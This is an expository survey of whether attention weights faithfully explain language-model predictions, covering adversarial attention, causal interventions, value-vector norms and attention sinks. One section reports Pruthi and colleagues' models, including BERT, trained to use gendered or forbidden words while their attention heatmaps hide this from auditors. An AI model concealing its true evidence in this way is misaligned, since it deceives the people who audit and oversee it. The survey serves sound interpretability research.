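The LSTM's weights beat both alternatives on every dataset. On the diabetes notes, they let a network without access to context score close to the full LSTM's 0.775. So the weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights, from the fourth test, work much worse on three of the four datasets, with anemia the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute that exception to skewed data and to an adversary whose weights stayed closer to the originals.

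It is unclear how much this result shows about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the weights capture a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model, but a faithful explanation has to be about the model. The weights could mark words that are generally informative about diabetes even if this LSTM relied on other evidence. They also come from a network that had processed the whole text, so they may encode some of the context.

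The adversary's poor result has a similar limit, because weights that are useless for picking out words may still describe which of its own hidden states the adversary relies on. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) found some support for this in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They estimated the mutual information between hidden states and the output, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. Even in LSTMs they had trained to move attention away from the original weights, larger weights tended to go to the more informative states.

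### An adversary for the whole dataset

The fourth test answers the demand for a rival model. Wiegreffe and Pinter took an ordinary trained model, the base, and trained a second one to copy its predictions with different attention. For each text, the second model minimises

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here ŷₐ and αₐ are the adversary's prediction and weights, and ŷ_b and α_b are those of the base. The first term is the total variation distance between the predictions, so training pushes it down. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

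KL(αₐ ‖ α_b) = Σ αₐ log(αₐ/α_b)

which is large when the adversary puts weight where the base put almost none. The minus sign rewards that difference, and λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 0 the adversary only imitates. As λ grows, it gives up some accuracy of imitation for more distant weights. Unlike the per-text search, one set of parameters has to do this for every text, including texts it did not see in training.

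The results for two datasets show the size of the trade-off. Divergence is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base weights, and its maximum is about 0.69.

| Dataset | λ | Divergence of weights | Average change in prediction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
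| Film reviews | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.643 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in prediction against the divergence of the attention weights. The longer the curve stays flat, the easier attention is to manipulate. Most of their curves stay low for a long way, which they concede supports Jain and Wallace. They also stress that the per-text search exaggerated the effect, because it reached larger divergences with less change in prediction than any trained adversary could. In one film review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances", the per-text search put all the weight on a single token, whereas the trained adversary spread its weight over several words. The prediction was above 0.998 in both cases.

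In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe presented two readings of these plots. A steep rise in the prediction error suggests that the weights are hard to manipulate, which supports attention as a faithful explanation. But the vertical axis covers only small differences, and changing the seed already produces considerable variation, which weakens that support. The film review results fit the second reading well. An adversary can move its weights almost as far as possible while changing its predictions by only about one percentage point on average, and its F1 hardly changes.

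The average is misleading for the diabetes notes because only about a fifth of the test notes are positive. An adversary can do badly on those while the average change stays small. F1, which depends on the positive notes, falls from 0.779 to 0.643. When Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the positive notes separately, the curve climbed early, as they had expected for a class identified by a few telling words.

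Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the test and found it hard to draw conclusions from the results. The adversary has to reproduce the base model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so it probably learns the same patterns in the data and ends up with similar attention. That would make rival weights look rarer than they are. Nobody can tell whether very different weights are a misleading explanation or another good one without knowing which words could reasonably justify the prediction.

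### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked a more practical question. Suppose a company must show that its model ignores gender. Could it train the model to use gendered words while the heatmap stays dark on them? They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

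penalty = −λ log(1 − w)

where w is the total attention weight on the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when they get no weight and grows without limit as they approach all of it. For BERT, which has many heads, one version penalised the average over heads. Another penalised the head with the largest w, in case an auditor went through the heads one by one.

They chose tasks that are hard without the forbidden words. The first was to tell physicians from surgeons in a set of short biographies, from which they had removed most female surgeons and male physicians so that gender became a useful clue. The second was to identify the gender of the pronouns in a text. For the third, they attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to a film review and forbade the whole review. The last was to predict admission to graduate school from reference letters, with the student's rank and percentile forbidden.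 The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent and the most attention that any single head gave to the forbidden words.

| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy / attention | With the penalty: accuracy / attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0 | 97.2 / 99.7% | 97.4 / under 0.001% |
| Gender of pronouns | 72.8 | 100 / 99.7% | 99.8 / under 0.0001% |
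| Review plus distractor | 50.4 | 90.8 / 96.2% | 90.2 / under 0.001% |
| Reference letters | 68.2 | 74.7 / 28.9% | 75.9 / under 0.01% |

The second and third rows are the strongest evidence. No model could reach 90% on the reviews without using their text, yet no head's attention map shows that BERT used it. For the biographies, the gap is only about two points, so accuracy alone is weaker evidence that the model used gender. On most tasks, simpler models also stayed accurate while their attention maps hid which words they used, but on the reviews an LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%.

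Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the simpler models kept their accuracy. The LSTM moved information from the pronouns into neighbouring states before attention was applied, so it still got over 99% of the gender labels right when the researchers set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training. A model with no encoder cannot move information this way, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%. This model had made the pronouns' vectors longer to compensate for their small weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

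These tricks make a heatmap misleading in different ways. In the LSTM, the low weight at "she" is accurate, since the model did not need that state, but the label is wrong because the word's information is in other states. In the model without an encoder, the weight is misleading because it leaves out the length of the vector, though the label is right. Pruthi and colleagues did not measure which trick BERT used. They had blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer, so BERT could not pass the information along as the LSTM did. The [CLS] position could still attend to both groups, but it put almost no weight on the forbidden words.

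To test whether the maps fool people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 biographies each under three kinds of heatmap, all from LSTMs with about 96% accuracy. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention, but none with the manipulated attention or with an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. They also rated how well the heatmaps captured the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 4. Ordinary attention scored 3.00. The manipulated maps scored nearly as high, at 2.67, because they still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine". The adversary's maps scored only 1.00, since they usually highlighted one uninformative word. The study had only three raters, though they agreed almost perfectly.

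These models compute the misleading weights themselves, so the objection that nobody's model produces such weights doesn't apply. But ordinary training doesn't include the penalty that produced them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often attention misleads by accident. The result matters a lot for audits, because someone who receives a model and its heatmaps usually can't tell what objective the developer trained it on.

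### Training that keeps weights close to words

If one training objective can weaken the link between attention weights and words, another might strengthen it. Mohankumar and colleagues' penalty on similar hidden states made predictions more sensitive to shuffling the weights. They also tried a stricter design, which subtracts from each new state the part that points in the average direction of the states before it. Both methods usually lowered accuracy little, if at all. On questions about CNN articles, however, accuracy dropped from 63.1% to 58.2% with the penalty and to 54.3% with the stricter design. On one artificial question-answering task, the stricter design raised accuracy from 40.1% to 56.1%.

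On Yelp reviews, the standard LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which made up 11.0% of the tokens. The penalty reduced punctuation's share of attention to 3.1%. Annotators preferred the heatmaps from the model trained with the penalty for 72.3% of Yelp reviews and 99.0% of simple questions. These figures concern plausibility. The better evidence for faithfulness is that removing states in order of attention changed the model's decisions sooner, and that attention usually agreed more closely with gradients. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on natural language inference.

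Tutek and Šnajder tied each hidden state directly to its own word. One method penalises the squared distance between the hidden state hₜ and the word's input vector eₜ. Another also trains the LSTM to predict words masked in the text, which encourages it to retain information about individual words. On film reviews, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in a standard model, 43.3 points with the distance penalty, and 26.5 points with word prediction. Before any shuffling, the methods reduced F1 by about one point. Appending eₜ to the hidden state made almost no difference, presumably because the output layer could ignore it.

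They diagnosed the problem by feeding the output layer one hidden state at a time to see what it would predict if that state had all the attention weight. In the standard model for AG News, an average state gave the correctly predicted class a probability of 0.887. Nearly every word's state, even a neutral word's, was enough to predict the class, so it hardly mattered how the weight was distributed. The distance penalty lowered the average to 0.615, closer to 0.5, which would favor neither class.

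A prediction that changes when the weights are shuffled depends on them, but this sensitivity doesn't establish faithfulness, because the weights may still rank the words badly. Tutek and Šnajder also define relevant words by human judgement, which brings plausibility back into a test of faithfulness. They call their methods a step forward but by no means foolproof, and the benefit often shrank in early trials with deeper LSTMs.

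Bibal and colleagues describe related work that extended to BERT. Chrysostomou and Aletras multiply each attention weight by a learned score for the word itself, and report more faithful explanations than their baselines gave. Training the model to put its attention weight on only a few words seems to backfire. Meister and colleagues found that it generally lowered the agreement between attention and other measures of importance.

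### What the two sides agreed on

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, warned against any single verdict on attention and urged researchers to test their own model and task. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe presented much of their dispute as settled. They agreed that both sides had wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions, that both had found adversarial weights with varying success, and that whether attention is a faithful explanation depends on the dataset and the model. In their view, attention in LSTMs can be faithful under certain conditions. They also agreed that plausibility needs separate evaluation, and that faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. Researchers therefore have to justify the properties they test as well as report the results.

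For the general-purpose transformers of 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe judged that attention was "no longer very useful for instance-level explanations", the use that had started the argument. They still considered it important for understanding how these models work. They had meanwhile worked together on a different approach for BERT, which uses attention to select part of the text and then classifies based on that selection.

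## Whether changing a weight is a causal test

Both sides of the 2019 debate compared predictions made with different attention weights. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, object that such comparisons cannot establish what causes a prediction. Their objection is hard to judge without specifying whether the proposed cause is a word, an attention weight, or the hidden states from which a head computes its weights.

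### Three effects that can disagree

Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x. Let H be the hidden states that enter a head, α(H) the weights the head computes from them, and g(α, H) the output that results once the rest of the model has run. Each question then asks for the difference between two outputs:

effect of a word = f(x) − f(x without the word)

effect of a weight = g(α, H) − g(α′, H)

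effect of a hidden state = g(α(H), H) − g(α(H′), H′)

Here α′ is an altered set of weights, and H′ is H with one state replaced. Deleting a word can change the hidden states at every other position, and therefore the weights too. Altering a weight leaves all the hidden states entering the head unchanged. Replacing one hidden state changes its key and value vectors, so the head computes new weights, but the other states stay the same.

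A made-up review, "dreadful film", shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a small classifier gives each position a score and outputs the weighted average. Negative numbers mean a negative verdict. The encoder has copied the evidence from "dreadful" into the state at "film", so both positions score −4. Without "dreadful" in the text, "film" would score 0. A neutral state also scores 0 and matches the head's query exactly as well as the state at "film" does.

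| Change | Weights ("dreadful", "film") | Scores | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.2 | −4, −4 | −4 | |
| Delete the word "dreadful" | only "film", 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Set the weight on "dreadful" to 0 and rescale | 0, 1 | −4, −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Replace the state at "dreadful" with a neutral one | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Replace only its value vector and keep the weights | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, −4 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

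All of these effects are correct, and someone who reports just one as "the influence of *dreadful*" has left out which question it answers. The same disagreement occurred in a real model, Pruthi and colleagues' LSTM, which needed the pronouns even though setting their attention weights to zero hardly affected its accuracy.

The last row of the table separates what a position contributes from how much attention it gets. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) uses this distinction to study positions that receive a lot of attention but add little to the output. One experiment replaces the value vector at such a position and keeps the attention weights. The other sets the position's attention weight to zero, rescales the remaining weights and leaves the values unchanged.

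### Woodward's account of causes

The philosopher James Woodward holds that a causal explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. On his interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A falling barometer needle predicts a storm, but forcing the needle down does not bring one, because low air pressure causes both the fall and the storm. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) describes the intervention as a kind of switch and adds that the relationship between X and Y must be invariant, meaning it still holds when someone intervenes.

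Not every way of changing X is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions:

1. The intervention alone determines X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. It affects Y only through X. Handing out a useless drug fails this condition if patients recover faster because of the placebo effect.
3. Nothing that brings about the intervention also affects Y by another route. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the needle fails here.
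4. It leaves Y's other causes unchanged, except for those on the path from X to Y.

An intervention with these properties is often called surgical. The causal effect of X on Y is the difference in Y when such interventions set X to two different values in the same background circumstances. The three effects above all have this form.

The exception in the fourth condition matters a lot for attention. If the variables between X and Y are allowed to change, the test shows whether X is a total cause of Y. To find out whether X is a direct cause, the experimenter also has to hold those variables fixed. The two answers can differ, for instance when X affects Y along two routes whose effects cancel out.

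### The argument of Grimsley and colleagues

Grimsley and colleagues apply this account to the experiments of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The explanation that people seek from attention is causal.
2. A causal explanation requires surgical interventions.
3. Nobody can intervene surgically on attention.
4. Therefore attention weights cannot causally explain a model's output.

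There is good evidence that people were looking for causes. Jain and Wallace expected that changing the weights would change the predictions, which makes sense only if the weights are supposed to affect the predictions. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found that other weights could give equivalent predictions, so it rejected the idea that a model made its predictions *because* it attended to certain words.

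Woodward's account of causation requires interventions to be surgical, but other theories don't. Some philosophers identify causes by tracing a physical process or a signal from cause to effect. On their view, a weight could be part of such a process even if changing it would have made no difference. Still, the 2019 experiments were manipulations, so it is fair to judge them by Woodward's standard.

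The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that surgery is impossible. Grimsley and colleagues say that an intervention is surgical only if it leaves all non-target variables unchanged. Attention is one part of a larger system, and it receives the results of a long series of earlier computations. Their diagram shows a variable D that affects H only through other variables. If those variables are held fixed, changing D has no effect on H, so they conclude that surgical intervention on this relationship is impossible. They also point out that altering weights doesn't produce smooth changes in the output, and they endorse Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that the experiments separate attention from the model it was trained with. They conclude that attention is not explanation "by definition".

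### What a program can hold fixed

A program can perform the intervention that is impossible according to this argument. It runs the model once, stores every hidden state, and then overwrites the attention weights in one head. It keeps the parameters and everything upstream of the head fixed, and recomputes everything downstream. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) gives a formula for a closely related operation, which multiplies the attention weights of all 12 heads in a layer by a grid of ones with a zero in the chosen cell. This stops one position from attending to another in that layer without changing any earlier computation.

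The procedure seems to meet Woodward's first two conditions. Jain and Wallace's adversarial search seems to meet the third as well, even though it used the hidden states to choose new weights and the hidden states also affect the output through the value vectors. The hidden states are identical in the two runs being compared, so they cannot account for any difference between the outputs.

Grimsley and colleagues' fourth condition requires more than Woodward does. In their diagram, the variables between D and H lie on the path from cause to effect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states explicitly that such variables may change. If they had to stay fixed, a light switch would not count as a cause of a lamp lighting, since flipping the switch does nothing when the current is held constant. Holding the intermediate variables fixed tests for direct causes. A program can run that test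 too, for example by changing a weight in an early layer and then restoring the original weights in all later layers.

Their other reasons are no stronger. A class label can change abruptly, but the probabilities that determine it vary continuously with the weights, and Woodward's account does not require smooth change. Their objection about training raises a reasonable question about how the model got its parameters, but the answer does not affect what a weight does in the trained model.

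A better objection, which Grimsley and colleagues do not make, is that the weights for one updated position sum to 1, so lowering one forces others to rise. Those other weights also affect the output, and they are not on the path from the first weight to the output. A change to a single weight therefore cannot be surgical if the sum stays at 1. One solution is to treat the whole row of weights as the variable and compare one row with another. Another is to leave the remaining weights alone and let the sum fall, as in the masking formula in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. Both interventions are causally sound, but neither isolates "the effect of this weight" in the way a reader of a heatmap might imagine.

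Few people have argued about the premise directly. Bastings and Filippova report it without disputing it. The Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* takes the opposite view, though it doesn't address Grimsley and colleagues. It describes deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems in which the causal relationships between all components are known. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, likewise treats a neural network as a complete causal graph from input to output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend using causal language to explain what such systems compute. The critics of the premise seem clearly right on this point.

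Grimsley and colleagues argue more persuasively towards the end of their paper that causal explanation fails once a chain has more variables than a person can follow. The Stanford AI Lab agrees that a step-by-step account of every operation does not answer the questions people have, such as whether a model treats groups fairly. However, the difficulty here is in making causes understandable, which gives no reason to doubt that interventions can find them.

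### Explanations that do not trace causes

Grimsley and colleagues believe that causal explanation is unavailable, so they recommend several other kinds of explanation. These are worth having even if the argument for them fails.

A mathematical explanation shows that a result had to hold. For example, the graph of old Königsberg's bridges explains why no walk could cross each bridge exactly once, without tracing any actual walk. The earlier finding that many different sets of attention weights give the same prediction also has a mathematical explanation. Whatever its words are, a long review has far more weights than conditions those weights must meet to keep the prediction the same.

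Minimal-model explanations show why the differences between systems are irrelevant to something they have in common. They could suit models that are trained from different seeds and have different attention maps but make the same predictions. A structural explanation uses a model to explain what the model represents, and the connection between the two must be justified separately. If researchers could show that a diabetes classifier represents how the disease appears in hospital notes, its attention maps might help to explain the disease, but explaining the classifier's prediction is a different task.

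On a pragmatic theory, an explanation answers a why-question against a particular contrast, such as why a review came out negative rather than neutral. On a psychological theory, an explanation only has to produce a sense of understanding, so a false one can succeed. Grimsley and colleagues think many attention heatmaps are psychological explanations presented as causal ones, and they call the result "causal fake news". They worry that a person who wants to overturn a decision will try to change factors that make no difference to it. That person needs a causal explanation, which the other kinds do not provide.

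### States the model never met in training

An intervention that changes only the chosen attention weights can still produce a misleading result. The new weights may give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training, so how those layers respond may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily an intervention can put a network in a state it would not reach naturally. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost state with the vertical coordinate of the topmost state gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. They also compared natural and altered states in real networks for three common intervention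 methods. With each method, the altered states diverged from the natural ones by more than the natural ones differed from each other.

Such a divergence can be harmless. If the next operation multiplies the state by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then v does not affect the result. In other cases the unnatural state activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, and the output may even change exactly as the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. A change that happens through an unusual pathway still shows that the weight can change the output, but the model may not normally reach its verdict that way.

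With attention, the risk depends on how far the new weights are from any the head would compute itself. Even Serrano and Smith's rescaling may produce a mixture of vectors unlike any that occurred in training. The risk is greater with Jain and Wallace's adversarial search, because they looked for weights as far from the original ones as possible.

Deleting words has the same weakness. Bastings and Filippova note that a probability may drop because the shortened text is strange, rather than because the missing word was important. One remedy is to train the model on text with missing words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to reconstruct text in which a mask has replaced some of the tokens. It therefore has a trained representation of a position with no information. This makes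 it safer to remove input words from that model, but it doesn't make it safer to overwrite the model's attention weights.

A null result is also ambiguous, because the intervention may have been too weak. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* first verified that the intervention had redistributed 16 to 24% of the attention, then checked whether the language models' behaviour changed in the predicted direction.

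### A review with two damning words

Suppose a review consists of two neutral words plus "dreadful" and "tedious", and either of these damning words is enough for a negative verdict. The classifier has no encoder, so no word's state contains information about another. Each damning word scores −4 and each neutral word scores 0. Before softmax, the attention head gives each damning word a match of 4 and each neutral word a match of 0. The output layer converts the weighted average of the word scores into a probability.

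| Words present | Weight on each damning word | Weighted average | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both damning words | 0.49 | −3.93 | 98.1% |
| Either one alone | 0.96 | −3.86 | 97.9% |
| Neither | none | 0 | 50% |

Deleting either "dreadful" or "tedious" alone lowers the probability by only 0.2 percentage points, even though the two words together account for the entire prediction. In this model, setting a word's weight to zero and rescaling the rest gives exactly the same output as deleting the word, so both tests misleadingly suggest that neither word matters. The heatmap is the better guide here because it shows a weight of 0.49 on each word.

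Philosophers call this overdetermination, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes as a case where causes contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. Mueller warns that interpretability research will systematically miss such causes, because most of its methods change one thing at a time and check whether the effect changes.

In a related case, called pre-emption, only one cause acts, but another would replace it if it were absent. The head might put nearly all its weight on "dreadful" and shift it to "tedious" only if "dreadful" disappears. In the standard philosophical example, a second gunman would have fired if the first had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a solution that also works for attention, which is to hold the backup at its actual value, so that the second gunman does not shoot, and then change the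 first cause. For the review, this means keeping the weight on "tedious" low and moving the weight on "dreadful" to a neutral word, which changes the verdict.

When both words are active, the experimenter has to remove one before testing the other. With "tedious" gone, deleting "dreadful" lowers the probability from 97.9% to 50%. Adding either damning word back to the neutral words reveals its influence just as well. However, a long review may contain too many possible backups to test in every combination.

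One event can also influence a second, and the second a third, without the first influencing the third. In an example that Mueller retells, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, or survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a word may change a weight that affects the output, even though deleting the word leaves the output unchanged. Evidence for both effects is therefore not enough to show that the word mattered.

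### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about neural networks with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It separates what researchers can learn by observing a system, by intervening on it, and by asking what would have happened in one particular case. Applied to attention in a classifier of reviews, the scheme looks like this:

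| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of weights and verdicts | Large weights on damning words go with negative verdicts | The verdicts depend on those weights |
| Intervention on the weights in many reviews | Setting these weights to zero changes verdicts by a certain amount on average, in reviews like these | This head is *the* mechanism, or it will matter equally in other texts |
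| Counterfactual about one review | This verdict would have been different with other weights | The same is true of other reviews |

A heatmap by itself is an observation. The 2019 experiments added interventions, but "the model called this review negative because it attended to *dreadful*" is a claim about one case. Joshi and colleagues also warn against confusing sufficient causes with necessary ones. Restoring "dreadful" is sufficient to make the neutral review negative, but the word is not necessary for that verdict when "tedious" is present.

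A pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the methods had established. The study attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about counterfactuals than the case of attention weights seems to warrant. In Pearl's procedure, one infers the unobserved factors behind the actual outcome, changes the variable, and then works out the result with those factors held fixed. They say that standard interventions on a network's internal states perform only the second step, and that it is an open question when such interventions give true counterfactuals in transformers. But a deterministic classifier has no unobserved factors, since the input and the parameters fix everything. Rerunning it on the same review with different weights gives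 the counterfactual output for those weights. Their caution is more convincing for claims about concepts, such as "this head detects negativity", because an edit to the head may change several concepts at once and nobody has a complete list of them.

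## How one head turns weights into output

How much an attention weight matters depends on the vector it multiplies and on how later layers use the result.

### Weight times vector

A head sums its weighted value vectors and multiplies the total by an output matrix. Both operations are linear, so the result is the same if the matrix multiplies each value vector first and the sum comes afterwards. The head's output at position i is therefore

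yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW_V + b)W_O

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j, W_V and b turn it into a value vector, and W_O is this head's part of the output matrix. Position j contributes αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), the attention weight shown in the heatmap times a transformed vector that the heatmap does not show.

Suppose a later layer responds to one direction in the hidden state, and a larger value along that direction makes a negative verdict more likely. A head gives "the" a weight of 0.7, "dreadful" a weight of 0.2, and other words the remaining 0.1.

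| Position | Weight | What its vector adds along the direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "dreadful" | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

"The" is the brightest cell in the heatmap, but "dreadful" contributes more than eight times as much to the verdict.

If u is a vector of length 1 that points in the relevant direction, the contribution is αⱼ (u · f(xⱼ)). The direction u depends on the later layers and on which output one wants to explain, rather than on the head. A vector that matters a lot for the sentiment of a review may therefore not matter at all for its topic. Because the later layers are nonlinear, a contribution of 0.6 does not correspond to any fixed change in probability.

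Serrano and Smith multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight. The product estimates how much such a contribution affects the prediction, because the gradient equals the transformed vector's component along the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, multiplied by that rate of change.

### The length of the vectors

Measuring the length of a contribution is easier than finding the direction that matters. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the weight α with the length ‖αf(x)‖. They compared the two in BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, with about 122 tokens per pair.

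In an average head, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) was 22% of the mean length. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For ordinary words, length was almost unrelated to weight (rank correlation −0.06). Weights within one head can differ by far more than 22%, so for most words the heatmap of weights should show a similar pattern to the lengths of f(x) multiplied by its weight.

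The exceptions are the tokens that dominate many BERT heatmaps. For [SEP], a special token that marks the end of each text, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. It was −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for commas and periods. Where these tokens got large weights, their vectors tended to be short, and the two largely cancelled out. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its weight. BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words through their vectors, which a heatmap of weights cannot show.

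Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the original use of attention heatmaps, matching words between languages. They trained transformers to translate German into English, then matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the longest contribution. The table shows the error rate against human alignments, averaged over five training runs.

| English word matched to the source | Layer | By weight | By length |
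|---|---|---|---|
| The word the decoder is about to produce | Average over layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| The word the decoder is about to produce | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word the decoder has just received | Average over layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| The word the decoder has just received | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Lengths beat weights in every row, and the best result also beats fast_align, a standard alignment program, which scored 28.4. But the choice of layer and of English word makes a bigger difference than switching from weights to lengths. Agreement with human alignments is a test of plausibility, so it shows that the lengths pick out sensible source words but is weaker evidence that the translation depended on those words.

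Ranking contributions by length can also mislead, because length ignores direction. Suppose the vector at "the" in the earlier example has a length of 10, of which only 0.1 lies along the direction that matters, while the vector at "dreadful" lies entirely along it. The contributions then have lengths of 7 and 0.6, and the ranking by length is as misleading as the heatmap. Two long contributions can also point in opposite directions and cancel out, within one head or between heads. The bias b causes a small distortion too. Because the weights sum to 1, b adds the same vector to the output whatever the weights are, but it still counts towards the length of every f(x).

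### Attention that adds little

Softmax forces the weights for each position to sum to 1, so a head cannot give every position a weight of zero, even when no position holds anything useful. It can still produce an output close to zero by putting its weight on a position with a very short vector.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found signs of this before anyone had measured the vectors. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to [SEP], which appears twice in a passage of up to 128 tokens. An even spread would have given it about 1/64.

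Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, for cases in which a head's function does not apply. For example, a head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and for words other than nouns it attends mostly to [SEP]. If [SEP] instead gathered information about the whole passage for other positions to use, heads updating [SEP] should attend broadly to the passage, but they gave over 90% of their weight to the [SEP] tokens themselves.

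To test this, they measured how much a small change in each attention weight affects BERT's training loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in its weight had very little effect on the loss. This fits with the short vectors because, if g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, the gradient with respect to weight αⱼ is g · f(xⱼ), which has to be small when f(xⱼ) is short. The two studies therefore support each other, although they measured different quantities.

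### First-token sinks in language models

In language models that generate text, the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text, usually plays this role. Positions that attract a lot of attention despite having little meaning are called attention sinks, a name from Xiao and colleagues. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

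Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, looked for the conditions that produce sinks. With a lower threshold of 0.3, they found a first-token sink in 99% of the heads of Llama 3 8B on ordinary text and 91% on random sequences of tokens, so the sink has little to do with the meaning of the text.

They also found that the first token's hidden state was much longer than the others, while its value vectors were much shorter. Someone who measured the length of the hidden state instead of the transformed vector would wrongly conclude that the sink adds a lot.

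Gu and colleagues trained small language models with an extra slot in every head. The slot had a learned key but a value vector fixed at zero, so it could attract attention, but even a weight of 0.99 on it would add nothing to the output. The sink moved from the first token to this slot, which became a sink in 73% of heads, and the models predicted text as well as before. When the fixed value vector was long instead of zero, the slot was a sink in only 1.5% of heads, and the first token became one again in 26%. These heads thus learned to send spare attention where it would add little to the output.

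Barbero and colleagues describe a head that shows the same pattern in a trained language model, Google's Gemma 7B. The head, in the first layer, attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the beginning marker otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe's value vector was the longest and the marker's was the shortest. The head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise, though a heatmap shows a bright cell in both cases.

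### Why an empty position can still matter

A sink can be important to the model even though its vector adds nothing. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a sink whose vector is zero and 0.1 on a word whose vector has a component of 3 along the direction that matters. The output along that direction is 0.3. Removing the sink shifts the whole weight of 1 to the word and raises the output to 3. This change of 2.7 matches the earlier formula α(m − h), here 0.9 × (3 − 0).

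If the experimenter sets the sink's weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, the output stays at 0.3. The sink therefore matters only if the remaining weights can grow. Clark and colleagues compute gradients as if each weight could change alone, so their gradients would not include the effect of the other weights growing.

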